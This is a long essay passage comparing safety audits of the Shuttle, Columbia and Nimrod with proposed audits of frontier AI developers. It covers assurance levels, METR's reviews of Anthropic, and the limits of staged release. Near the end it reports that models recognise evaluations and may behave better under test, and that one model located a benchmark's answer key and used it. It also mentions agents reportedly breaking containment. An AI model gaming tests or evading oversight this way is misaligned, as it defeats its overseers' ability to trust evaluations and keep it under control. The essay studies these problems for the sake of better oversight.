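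These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Shuttle engineers tracked thousands of possible failures, and an outsider in 2002 would have had little reason to single out foam. But an auditor who didn't know which warning would matter could still have seen that managers handled warnings badly.

### The 1988 audit of the Shuttle

After Challenger, the Rogers Commission asked for an outside panel to check NASA's review of the Shuttle's hazards. A National Research Council committee under Alton Slay, a retired Air Force general, spent 14 months on the resulting process audit, *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988).

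The committee first planned to examine only NASA's hazard analyses, failure analyses and list of critical items. It soon widened its scope to everything NASA did to assess and manage risk, because it could not judge the analyses without knowing how managers used them. Members visited NASA centres and contractors, studied the engines and boosters in detail, and investigated concerns about software, structural strength and spare parts.

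The committee found NASA's written safety policies complete but had many criticisms of how NASA carried them out. The most serious critical items were parts whose failure could destroy the Shuttle or kill its crew. NASA's policy was not to fly with such parts, so engineers wrote a rationale for keeping each one and managers granted a waiver. The committee thought these rationales were biased towards proving the design "safe", sometimes despite significant evidence to the contrary. NASA also waived an average of two of its own launch criteria per launch. The company that built the orbiters did the work of certifying them, and IBM did the "independent" checks on software it had written. NASA had so many boards and panels that individuals could lose sight of their own responsibility.

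The committee could discover all this without identifying a new way for the Shuttle to fail. It recommended that NASA rank the critical items by probability, have someone independent evaluate the rationales, and list launch criteria that nobody could waive. It also wanted NASA to report every anomaly from a flight to the people deciding on the next launch, who would have to justify in writing what they did about it.

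*Risk Assessment and Risk Management*, a chapter of the National Research Council's audit, states that safety offices cannot "assure safe operation". It says they can assure only that people have evaluated the risks by approved methods and are keeping the system within the resulting limits.

### Why the audit did not save Columbia

NASA acted on some of the committee's advice, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found similar problems 15 years later. By then the most critical category had 4,222 items, and about three-quarters of them had waivers. NASA had left more than 36% of those waivers unreviewed for ten years. The 1988 committee had also asked for an analysis of the Shuttle as a single system, but in 2001 NASA stopped requiring Boeing to analyse hazards across the whole vehicle.

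Other reviewers had warned NASA. In 1990, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the programmes they were supposed to oversee. NASA never centralised the funding. A review team in 1999 and a task force in 2002 both concluded that safety staff still lacked independence. Meanwhile, the Shuttle's budget lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. The auditors had identified the problem correctly, but none of them could stop a flight or make NASA change.

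It is hard to say whether full compliance would have saved the crew. The 1988 recommendation would have required a written justification for continuing to fly after the previous foam loss. Writing it might have exposed the weak reasoning, but managers had already accepted the same reasoning in a formal review.

The audits were also poor predictors of when an accident would happen. The Shuttle flew 87 missions between its return to service in 1988 and the loss of Columbia, so anyone who expected a disaster because of NASA's management would have seemed wrong for more than 14 years. Reviewers also sometimes disagreed. In 1996, NASA's safety advisory panel concluded that cost-cutting had not created unacceptable risks, but the 1999 team said that the desire to cut costs was eroding NASA's ability to manage risk. Conditions may have worsened in those three years, but auditors can also be too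 lenient.

### A safety case that nobody had finished

A completed safety case can be dangerous if it persuades people to stop looking for hazards. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, and all 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had written a safety case that presented the Nimrod as safe.

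The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official investigation, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He said in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), that the Nimrod's safety case had taken four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in it, and few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

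The safety case listed the fatal hazard, but nobody had properly assessed it. According to the review's summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The risk of fire from the hot pipe was in both groups. The company nevertheless gave the Nimrod project team and QinetiQ, its independent adviser, the misleading impression that the work was complete.

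Haddon-Cave blames audits that look at process rather than substance, and quotes a witness at the earlier Ladbroke Grove rail crash inquiry who complained that auditors "chase paper trails". This criticism is fair for auditors who only check that a safety case exists and has the right signatures. But an auditor who knew nothing about aircraft fuel systems could have counted the open hazards, so a better process audit would have had a good chance of catching this problem.

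Attitudes mattered as well. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's finding that people assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying. Like the engineers who wrote the Shuttle's waivers, the people who wrote the safety case started from the conclusion that the system was safe. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable, but he wanted to rename them "risk cases" and have operators and maintainers help write them.

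### Five things to check

The table lists five questions an auditor can investigate without a hazard list. The warning signs come from Barth and colleagues and from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board.

| Question | What an auditor could do | A warning sign from the past |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does dissent reach decision-makers? | Choose several written objections and trace how far up they went | Engineers' emails about Columbia's wing never reached the mission's managers |
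| Does anyone investigate anomalies? | Take a sample of odd results and find out what people did before the next test or flight | NASA's problem database included foam strikes only if NASA had formally declared them anomalies |
| Who can stop work? | Ask when someone last did, and what happened to that person | NASA told investigators that any employee could stop an operation, but they found otherwise |
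| Does the schedule override safety? | Look for waivers and unfinished safety work just before deadlines | Pressure to decide within 120 days interfered with the FAA's review of SpaceShipTwo, a spaceplane that broke up on a test flight in 2014 |
| Does anyone compare predictions with results? | Take old forecasts and check them against what happened | NASA kept planning for regular Shuttle flights after faults had grounded the fleet three times |

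Auditors have to interpret the answers they get. If nobody has stopped work in five years, the work may have gone well or people may be afraid to speak. The US Navy's reactor programme sensibly requires its managers to examine a proposal critically themselves when nobody offers a minority opinion.

The evidence that these signs predict accidents is limited. Barth and colleagues studied eight spaceflight mishaps and found inadequate technical controls or risk management in all eight, and poor schedule control in five. They did not study successful missions, so nobody can tell from their figures how often organisations with the same faults avoid accidents.

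Better figures exist for independent checks of the hardware. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit, verifies that the US Air Force's rockets are ready to launch. The Columbia board reported that 2.9% of those rockets failed, compared with 14.6% of commercial ones. The rockets may have differed in other ways, such as maturity. The corporation also had its own laboratories and examined designs and hardware, so the lower failure rate is only partly evidence of the value of auditing procedures.

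### Can good management prevent accidents?

Charles Perrow, a sociologist, argued after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island that some systems will have accidents, which he called "normal", however well people manage them. These systems are interactively complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, so trouble in one part spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow thought extra safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium added for safety broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt.

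High-reliability theorists, including Karlene Roberts, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini, replied that some organisations run hazardous systems with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, among others, and credited the good records to agreement that safety comes first, authority for people on the spot, constant learning and plenty of backups. On a carrier, for example, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

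In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticise both sides. They think Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also simplify a design, separate its parts, use less dangerous materials or add general protections, such as a ship's lifeboats.

The objections to high-reliability theory matter more for new systems. Roberts identifies reliable organisations by their record, as those that could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. The builder of a first-of-a-kind system has no such record. La Porte and Consolini also describe organisations with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations", which the builder of a new system lacks. Air traffic control supports Perrow's view, since it is safe partly because its designers made it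 loosely coupled by dividing the sky into sectors and keeping aircraft far apart.

Researchers who choose organisations for their safe records also cannot tell how many others with the same habits had accidents. Even an excellent record may prove little. The Columbia board cited the US Navy's reactor programme as a model because it had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. But a fleet with the same rate of core melts as the world's commercial reactors would have about a one in three chance of running that long without one. The Navy's record alone is therefore not enough to show that its management is better, though it may well be.

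The board used high-reliability theory to describe the culture NASA needed, and Perrow's theory to warn that extra layers of protection are not always an improvement. Using both was reasonable because they conflict mainly over whether accidents are inevitable, and an auditor can recognise that a manager is ignoring engineers without settling that question.

### Hazards that nobody has noticed

The argument so far has depended on hazards that somebody noticed. Barth and colleagues also quote a discouraging line from an Aerospace Corporation study: "Risks identified are rarely realized, risks realized were rarely identified." The study's title refers to risks identified when a programme begins, whereas most of the warnings before Apollo 1, Challenger and Columbia came later, from tests and flights. Both observations can be true, because people may fail to foresee a hazard on paper and then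 notice it when the system behaves strangely.

This is the main way that a healthy organisation can protect against hazards that nobody has identified. It depends on two things:

share of hazards caught = w × a

Here w is the share of serious hazards that give some warning before they cause a disaster, and a is the share of those warnings that the organisation acts on in time. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good organisation acts on 90% of warnings and a bad one on 30%. If 80% of hazards give a warning, the good organisation catches 72% of hazards and the bad one 24%. If only 10% give a warning, those shares fall to 9% and 3%. The good organisation still catches three times as many hazards as the bad one, but it misses 91% of them.

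Skylab, the first American space station, shows how capable people can fail when w is low. Its meteoroid shield tore off during its uncrewed launch in 1973. Engineers under "experienced and competent leadership" had missed two major hazards in six years of reviews. An auditor could have noticed that no single engineer was responsible for the shield, but appointing one might not have revealed how air would flow around it.

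An auditor can estimate a from how the organisation handled past warnings. Estimating w is much harder because it depends mostly on the technology and on how people introduce it. Introducing a system in small steps can raise w, because a fault may then cause a small problem before a large one. Good management is therefore more reassuring when a developer takes this approach than when the first sign of trouble could be a catastrophe.

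## What do audits of frontier AI developers check?

Audits of frontier AI developers are new, and several of the best-known ones have examined what a company wrote about its own risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes much more extensive audits, in which independent auditors would get deep access to confidential information, check a company's safety claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

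### Four kinds of risk and four levels of assurance

The proposal covers four categories of risk:

- Misuse, such as criminals using a model to plan a cyberattack.
- Unintended behaviour, such as a model deleting important files or pursuing a goal nobody gave it.
- Failures of information security, such as the theft of a model.
- Harmful social effects, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

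Brundage and colleagues compared these categories with the latest 300 entries in a public database of AI incidents. The categories covered every entry that involved frontier AI and did very significant harm. This is a sensible check, but it can only show that the list fits past incidents.

Under the proposal, auditors would examine the whole company, because an audit of one model can be accurate and still mislead. For example, a company's public chatbot may be well controlled while its staff use an internal tool with fewer restrictions. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much auditors see and how confident they can be. The dates in the table are forecasts from January 2026, and the last two assume that large investments begin soon.

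| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What auditors could still miss | When feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; use of the model and some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between documents and practice; hidden systems | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months; test logs, safety cases and interviews across the company | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment | Early to mid-2026 |
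| AAL-3 | Years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | The company has run no secret training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception; tampered hardware | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records and surprise inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Unknown ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 |

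Auditors would examine both procedures and models at every level. At AAL-1 they would run their own tests for dangerous abilities, which provide product evidence, and interview staff about how the company is organised. At AAL-2 they would repeat some of the company's tests and read the records of its release decisions. AAL-3 adds research on how the models work internally, but much of the extra work at the top two levels is meant to detect whether a company is hiding something.

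The levels therefore mainly describe how far auditors can trust what a company tells them. They are much less useful for judging whether the company has thought of every hazard, since an honest company could pass at AAL-4 with a hazard that nobody there had imagined. Brundage and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that even AAL-3 would leave open "unknown weaknesses in state-of-the-art alignment techniques". Alignment techniques are the methods developers use to make a model pursue the goals they intend.

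They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

### Auditors who report to the board

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes auditors who work for the company but report directly to its board. Banks and listed companies already have such auditors. Outside specialists could do some or all of the work, though the company would then have to share more secrets.

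Auditors could check a model, the systems around it, or the company's governance. An audit of the model is the most direct, because it tests whether safeguards block harmful answers and whether the company's tests reflect how the model behaves. Its results also go out of date fastest, as people find new ways around the safeguards. An audit of the surrounding systems covers access controls, monitoring and incident response. It can establish whether staff would notice someone bypassing the safeguards, but not how often such attempts succeed.

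A governance audit examines who can approve or block a release and whether bad news reaches the board. Gomez and colleagues consider this the cheapest kind of audit and the one whose findings stay valid longest. That may be partly because the findings depend so little on the model. Their paper cites the credit agency Equifax as a warning. Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures but did not patch known weaknesses before attackers exploited them in 2017.

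Internal auditors decide what to examine based on an assessment of the company's risks, so an incomplete hazard list can also distort the audit plan. Professional standards require a new assessment at least once a year, but frontier AI developers release a major model roughly every 110 days. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest that more ambitious companies also prepare for unscheduled reviews, which auditors could finish within six to eight weeks of an unexpected event.

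### What the law requires

The European Union and California have both written rules for frontier AI developers, but only the EU's rules clearly call for a search for risks beyond those they name.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, which the European Commission can enforce from August 2026. Companies that sign the Code must assess four risks from their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also list other risks the model could pose and decide which are serious enough to manage. Their testing must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and the Code usually requires independent outside evaluators to test the model too. Companies must also make the board or an equivalent body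 responsible for assurance that risk management is adequate, and Gomez and colleagues think internal audit could help with this.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train very large models and have annual revenues above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside assessors and manage the risks of using models internally. The law also protects whistleblowers and requires companies to report serious incidents to the state, but it does not require an independent audit.

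SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk involving particular kinds of conduct, including a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. A company may look for other hazards, but the law does not require it, and the definition excludes hazards that nobody could have foreseen. Incident reports could still help the state learn about such hazards after they appear.

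Brundage and colleagues judge that the EU Code fully covers three of their four risk categories and partly covers social effects. They find that California's SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act fully cover only information security and do not cover social effects. The California rules may not last in their present form. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would override significant parts of state law.

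### METR's review of Anthropic

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that severe misalignment it does not know about is very unlikely to pervade its models. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic supports this claim with four kinds of evidence: experience with its earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way it trained the models in question, and tests of those models. The argument therefore combines a track record, process evidence and product evidence.

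Anthropic also separately claims that its "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning roughly that it has considered enough of the ways misalignment could lead to catastrophe. Stating this openly is useful because a reviewer can then challenge it. Safety cases often leave this claim as an assumption, as in the air-to-air missile example.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.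 After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They checked its argument but did not inspect the company. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

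Their reliance on limited ability is reasonable, because a model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whatever its goals. Limited ability is therefore a general protection, much as distance was for early reactors, but unlike distance it shrinks as models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

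The models' limited ability also decided an earlier review. In May, METR (2026) considered Anthropic's February argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research. METR would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but later evidence of the models' limits persuaded it. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

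Tests of alignment have a weakness of their own, which METR (2026) raised in a March review of an earlier Anthropic report. A model may notice that someone is testing it and behave better than usual. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and that a test would catch 80% of misaligned models without ever raising a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to

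0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%

If the model can usually recognise the test, so that the test catches only 20% of misaligned models, a model that passes still has an 8.2% chance of being misaligned. An auditor could confirm that the company ran the test exactly as planned without learning which of these figures applies.

Access has improved since the October review. METR's evaluators saw extensive confidential data for the November assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it could help rival developers. The evaluators could still publish their main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

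### Critics of AI audits and safety cases

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) that AI developers concentrate on what a model can do and neglect hazard analysis of the whole system. She proposed that developers first define the conditions in which people will use the system, as makers of self-driving cars do, because the same model may be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.

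People use a general-purpose model in far too many ways to list, which makes it harder both to analyze the model's hazards and to justify a general claim that it is safe. Hazard analysis is at least possible for a single product. In 2022, Khlaaf and colleagues published a hazard analysis framework they had developed at OpenAI for Codex, a model that writes computer code.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed. Most of these proposals try to show that a finished model is safe to release because tests have not revealed a problem. In other industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. The argument that an aircraft is safe to fly includes how its designers reduced the dangers at each stage, as well as the fact that it did not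 crash in tests.

Feakins and colleagues also find it unclear which hazards a safety case for frontier AI should cover and who should decide. One influential proposal covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask whether a badly specified goal counts as a hazard only when it could cause that much harm. They also warn that a safety case can turn into "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already believes, as happened with the Nimrod aircraft.

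Habli was also one of the York researchers who described a "large inductive gap" between a good process and good software. His current call for more evidence about development is compatible with that view. He and his colleagues want developers to record how particular decisions, such as removing information about weapons from the training data, reduce particular hazards, which a certificate of compliance with a standard would not show.

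The paper's own example has a gap similar to the one it criticises. To argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe, the example considers only two dangers, deception by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction. The paper presents it as a basic illustration, but a full version would still need a reason to believe that the other dangers were negligible.

An early paper on AI safety cases says developers could adapt its framework to decisions about training, and later work discusses development in more detail. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing a finished model is not enough. They want auditors to consider training, internal use and governance together, and they call for research on a safety case for a whole company.

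Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an outsider to prove or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She supports outside evaluators but thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She seems right about the claim that a model is safe, but auditors can already check narrower claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it described or followed its release procedure.

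### A surprise from unreleased models

A discovery announced in late 2026 gives a rough check on how well the earlier hazard lists worked.

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US standards for resisting quantum computers.

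Nobody had publicly identified these particular weaknesses, and they were on no list, but the general danger was already listed. Both companies were testing their models' abilities in cryptography, partly to give defenders time to act, and this procedure found the unlisted weaknesses. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. An auditor could have checked in advance, without knowing about the flaws, that such tests took place and that staff knew whom to tell about an alarming result.

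It also supports critics who object to safety cases that begin only at release. The dangerous knowledge existed once a model and its testers found it, so a safety case covering only public use would have come too late. Outsiders cannot judge how quickly the companies acted, because the companies are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

The discovery matters for auditing because an AAL-4 audit would use cryptography to prove that nobody had altered the company's records. In January, Brundage and colleagues had listed unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography among the few things that even an AAL-4 audit could miss. The companies have not named the affected algorithms, so it is unclear whether the flaws would affect those records, but designers of such audits now have a strong reason to use the newer standards.

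A team of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) might unexpectedly act less safely than a single agent, for instance if each agent relied on another to check the work.

Brundage and colleagues already describe this danger in general terms, warning that safe components can form an unsafe whole. Their warning does not specify what will go wrong in a team of agents or how to prevent it. An auditor who only confirmed that the agents reviewed each other's work would not know whether the reviews caught anything. Running the whole team on realistic tasks would be a better check.

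The cryptographic discovery suggests that a broad category is most useful when it leads someone to run an experiment. It does not show how many hazards are still missing from the lists, because people can only examine surprises that somebody has noticed.

### An audit of a company with no products

Safe Superintelligence, which the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, describes itself as having "one goal and one product", a safe superintelligence. It originally planned to release nothing before that product. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually.

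A company could train a very capable model and let only its 200 employees use it. With no sales, it would fall below SB 53's revenue threshold and would not have to publish a safety framework, though it would still have to report serious incidents. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models would probably not apply, because they mostly begin when a company puts a model on the European market. Any thorough audit would therefore have to be voluntary.

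If a company invites auditors in at AAL-2 and they find, after several months, that it followed all its procedures, that finding would support some claims about the company much more than others.

| Claim | Support from the audit | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The staff are competent | Moderate | They can plan and repeat difficult tests, but may lack the knowledge to recognise a new hazard |
| The company is honest | Moderate | Its records match what the auditors saw, though AAL-2 could miss long-running concealment |
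| The company would stop if necessary | Weak, unless it has stopped before | A written rule shows what managers intended before stopping became expensive |
| It has dealt with known hazards | Fairly strong, if auditors also repeated the tests | They can compare each hazard on the list with a safeguard and a result |
| The system is safe | Weak | The list may be incomplete, and the tests may not resemble later use |

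A developer's past decisions are the best evidence of its readiness to stop. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some training after a series of misalignment incidents in 2026. An auditor could find out who made such a decision, how long it lasted and what it cost. A written commitment is weaker evidence because managers can change it. Mowshowitz quotes a critic's complaint that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The imaginary company should find it easier to pause because it has no customers waiting for a product, but its investors may be impatient.

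A company without products also has little experience with how its model behaves in use. If each of the 200 employees gives the model 50 tasks a day for 250 working days, it will complete 2.5 million tasks in a year. By the rule of three, a year without a serious incident would suggest a rate below about 1.2 per million tasks. If the public then gave the model 100 million tasks a day, a rate at that limit would mean about 120 serious incidents a day. The true rate could be higher, because the public would use the model in ways that the employees never tried.

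## Do the precedents from reactors, spaceflight and drugs hold for AI?

When engineers had no track record, they limited the harm a failure could do and increased exposure in steps. AI developers can also increase exposure in steps, but they have nothing that limits harm as reliably as keeping people at a distance from reactors did.

| | Early reactors | Crewed spacecraft | New drugs | Frontier AI models |
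| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What limits the worst harm | Radioactive material in the core, and distance from the public | Number of people aboard or under the flight path | Dose and number of people who take it | Nothing that anyone can calculate in advance |
| What people can raise in steps | Power | Flights without a crew, then with animals, then with people | Dose, then number of people | Computing power, permissions, number of users |
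| How soon harm shows | Seconds to days for an accident, years for cancers | Usually during the flight | An hour to many months | Seconds for a deleted file, perhaps years for a hidden flaw |
| Who bears it | Workers and neighbours | Mainly the crew | Volunteers, then patients and sometimes their children | Users, and people who have never used the model |
| Who can halt the work | Operators, or a regulator that withholds fuel or a licence | Managers before launch; few options afterwards | Trial staff, the company or a regulator | The developer, unless others have copies |

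Astronauts and drug-trial volunteers agree to the risks they take, unlike a reactor's neighbours and most of the people an AI-assisted cyberattack could hurt. NASA's threshold of a 1 in 30 chance of losing a crew is therefore no guide to the risk an AI developer may impose on the public.

AI is easier to halt in one respect. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers in seconds, whereas a drug stays in the body and a melted reactor core stays hot. But the developer cannot switch off stolen copies or copies it has published.

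### Is there a limit on the harm?

The reactor committee could calculate how far away to keep the public because a reactor's power and running time determine how much radioactive material it contains. A comparable measure for AI would have to be available before anyone used the model and give an upper limit on the harm, whatever went wrong.

The computing power used to train a model is the easiest candidate to measure. It gives a rough idea of the model's abilities, but the relationship changes as methods improve. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's evaluators are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A fixed cap on training compute would therefore allow more capable models each year.

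The computing power available to run a model limits how many actions it can take. Chips that can run 1,000 copies, each taking one action a second, allow at most 86.4 million actions a day. But a single action may do a great deal of harm, and the limit no longer applies if someone steals the model and runs it on other chips.

Anyone who has an AI model's files can copy them, whereas radioactive material cannot multiply after it escapes. In this respect, AI is more like the microbe that NASA feared the Apollo astronauts might bring back. NASA could not have worked out how far such a microbe could spread by weighing the Moon rocks.

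Restricting access comes closer to what the reactor planners did. A model on a sealed computer, with no network connection and a handful of users, can affect the world only through those users. But the barrier is usually software, and a capable model may find a way through it, much as a reactor accident may damage the containment building. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, mentions revelations over a summer that groups of AI agents had broken containment and disrupted the public internet, often without the knowledge of the companies that built them.

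A model's limited ability also protects people, and METR relied on this when it judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but ability is hard to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no scale of AI capability has units that always mean the same improvement, the way one degree Celsius always means the same increase in temperature. A five-point gain on a benchmark might make no practical difference, or it might let a model complete a cyberattack without help.

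These measures work better together. A weak model with few chips and no network connection probably cannot do much damage. But nobody has a formula for converting these three limits into a maximum amount of harm, similar to the committee's rule for converting a reactor's power into a distance. Developers also loosen all three limits to make their models more useful.

### Can developers raise exposure in steps?

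A developer can train a small model before a large one, let its staff use the result, and release it to selected customers before offering it to everyone. Drug trials suggest that this approach works best when each step exposes few people, when danger rises with scale, and when any harm appears before the next step begins.

Training successively larger models helps if results at one size predict results at the next, and for average performance they do so fairly well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model should complete half the time. METR found that exponential growth fitted the time horizons of models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line.

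*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis, supports part of this. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% under every set of assumptions tried. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

For safety, however, a developer needs to know whether the next model will be able to do a particular dangerous thing, and an average is little help in predicting that. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time horizon alone was not enough to predict which group a given task would fall into.

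*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the underlying difference between AI development and older engineering. Engineers design an aircraft to a specification and then check that it does what they intended, whereas AI developers train a model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word, and discover afterwards what it can do.

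The pace of change has also surprised experts. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's best estimate was about 2 times, although its team would not have been surprised by 1.3.

Forecasts can also overestimate what a model can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google measured in their own employees' work. The estimated length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, so the gap there may be different. Still, a developer who used the chart to predict a model's performance on ordinary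 work would have greatly overestimated it.

The evidence so far suggests that developers can predict roughly how well the next model will do on the kinds of task they already measure. They still have to test at each step, because they cannot predict the model's particular abilities accurately enough.

Internal use involves few people, but in other ways it may be the largest step. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that companies have unreleased models stronger than the public ones and use them with far more computing power. Staff may also let a model work on the company's own code or on training its successor. This is like a drug trial that has only a few volunteers but starts them on the highest dose. To make internal use a cautious step, a developer would have to restrict the model's permissions at first and expand them later.

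Limited release is more like the middle stages of a drug trial. The developer can choose the customers, watch for problems and withdraw access. It will learn quickly about mistakes the model makes in customers' work, but much more slowly about harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so the next step may begin before such harms appear.

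### Models that recognise a test

Uranium undergoes fission in the same way whether or not anyone is running a test, and a drug molecule's chemistry doesn't depend on being in a trial either. Volunteers know they are in a trial and may feel better just because they expect to, but researchers can correct for this by giving other volunteers a placebo without telling them it is one.

AI models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best.

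That experiment measured what models can do when asked, but they also seem to recognise tests unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Anthropic looked inside a model for signs that it recognised a test. Anthropic found them in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark its questions came from, found the answer key and used it.

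Reading what a model writes is not a reliable way to tell whether it has noticed that it is being tested. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. In all six, the researchers could distinguish test questions from ordinary ones by the model's internal activity. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers on an honesty test contained no sign that it had noticed the test, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would contain such a sign.

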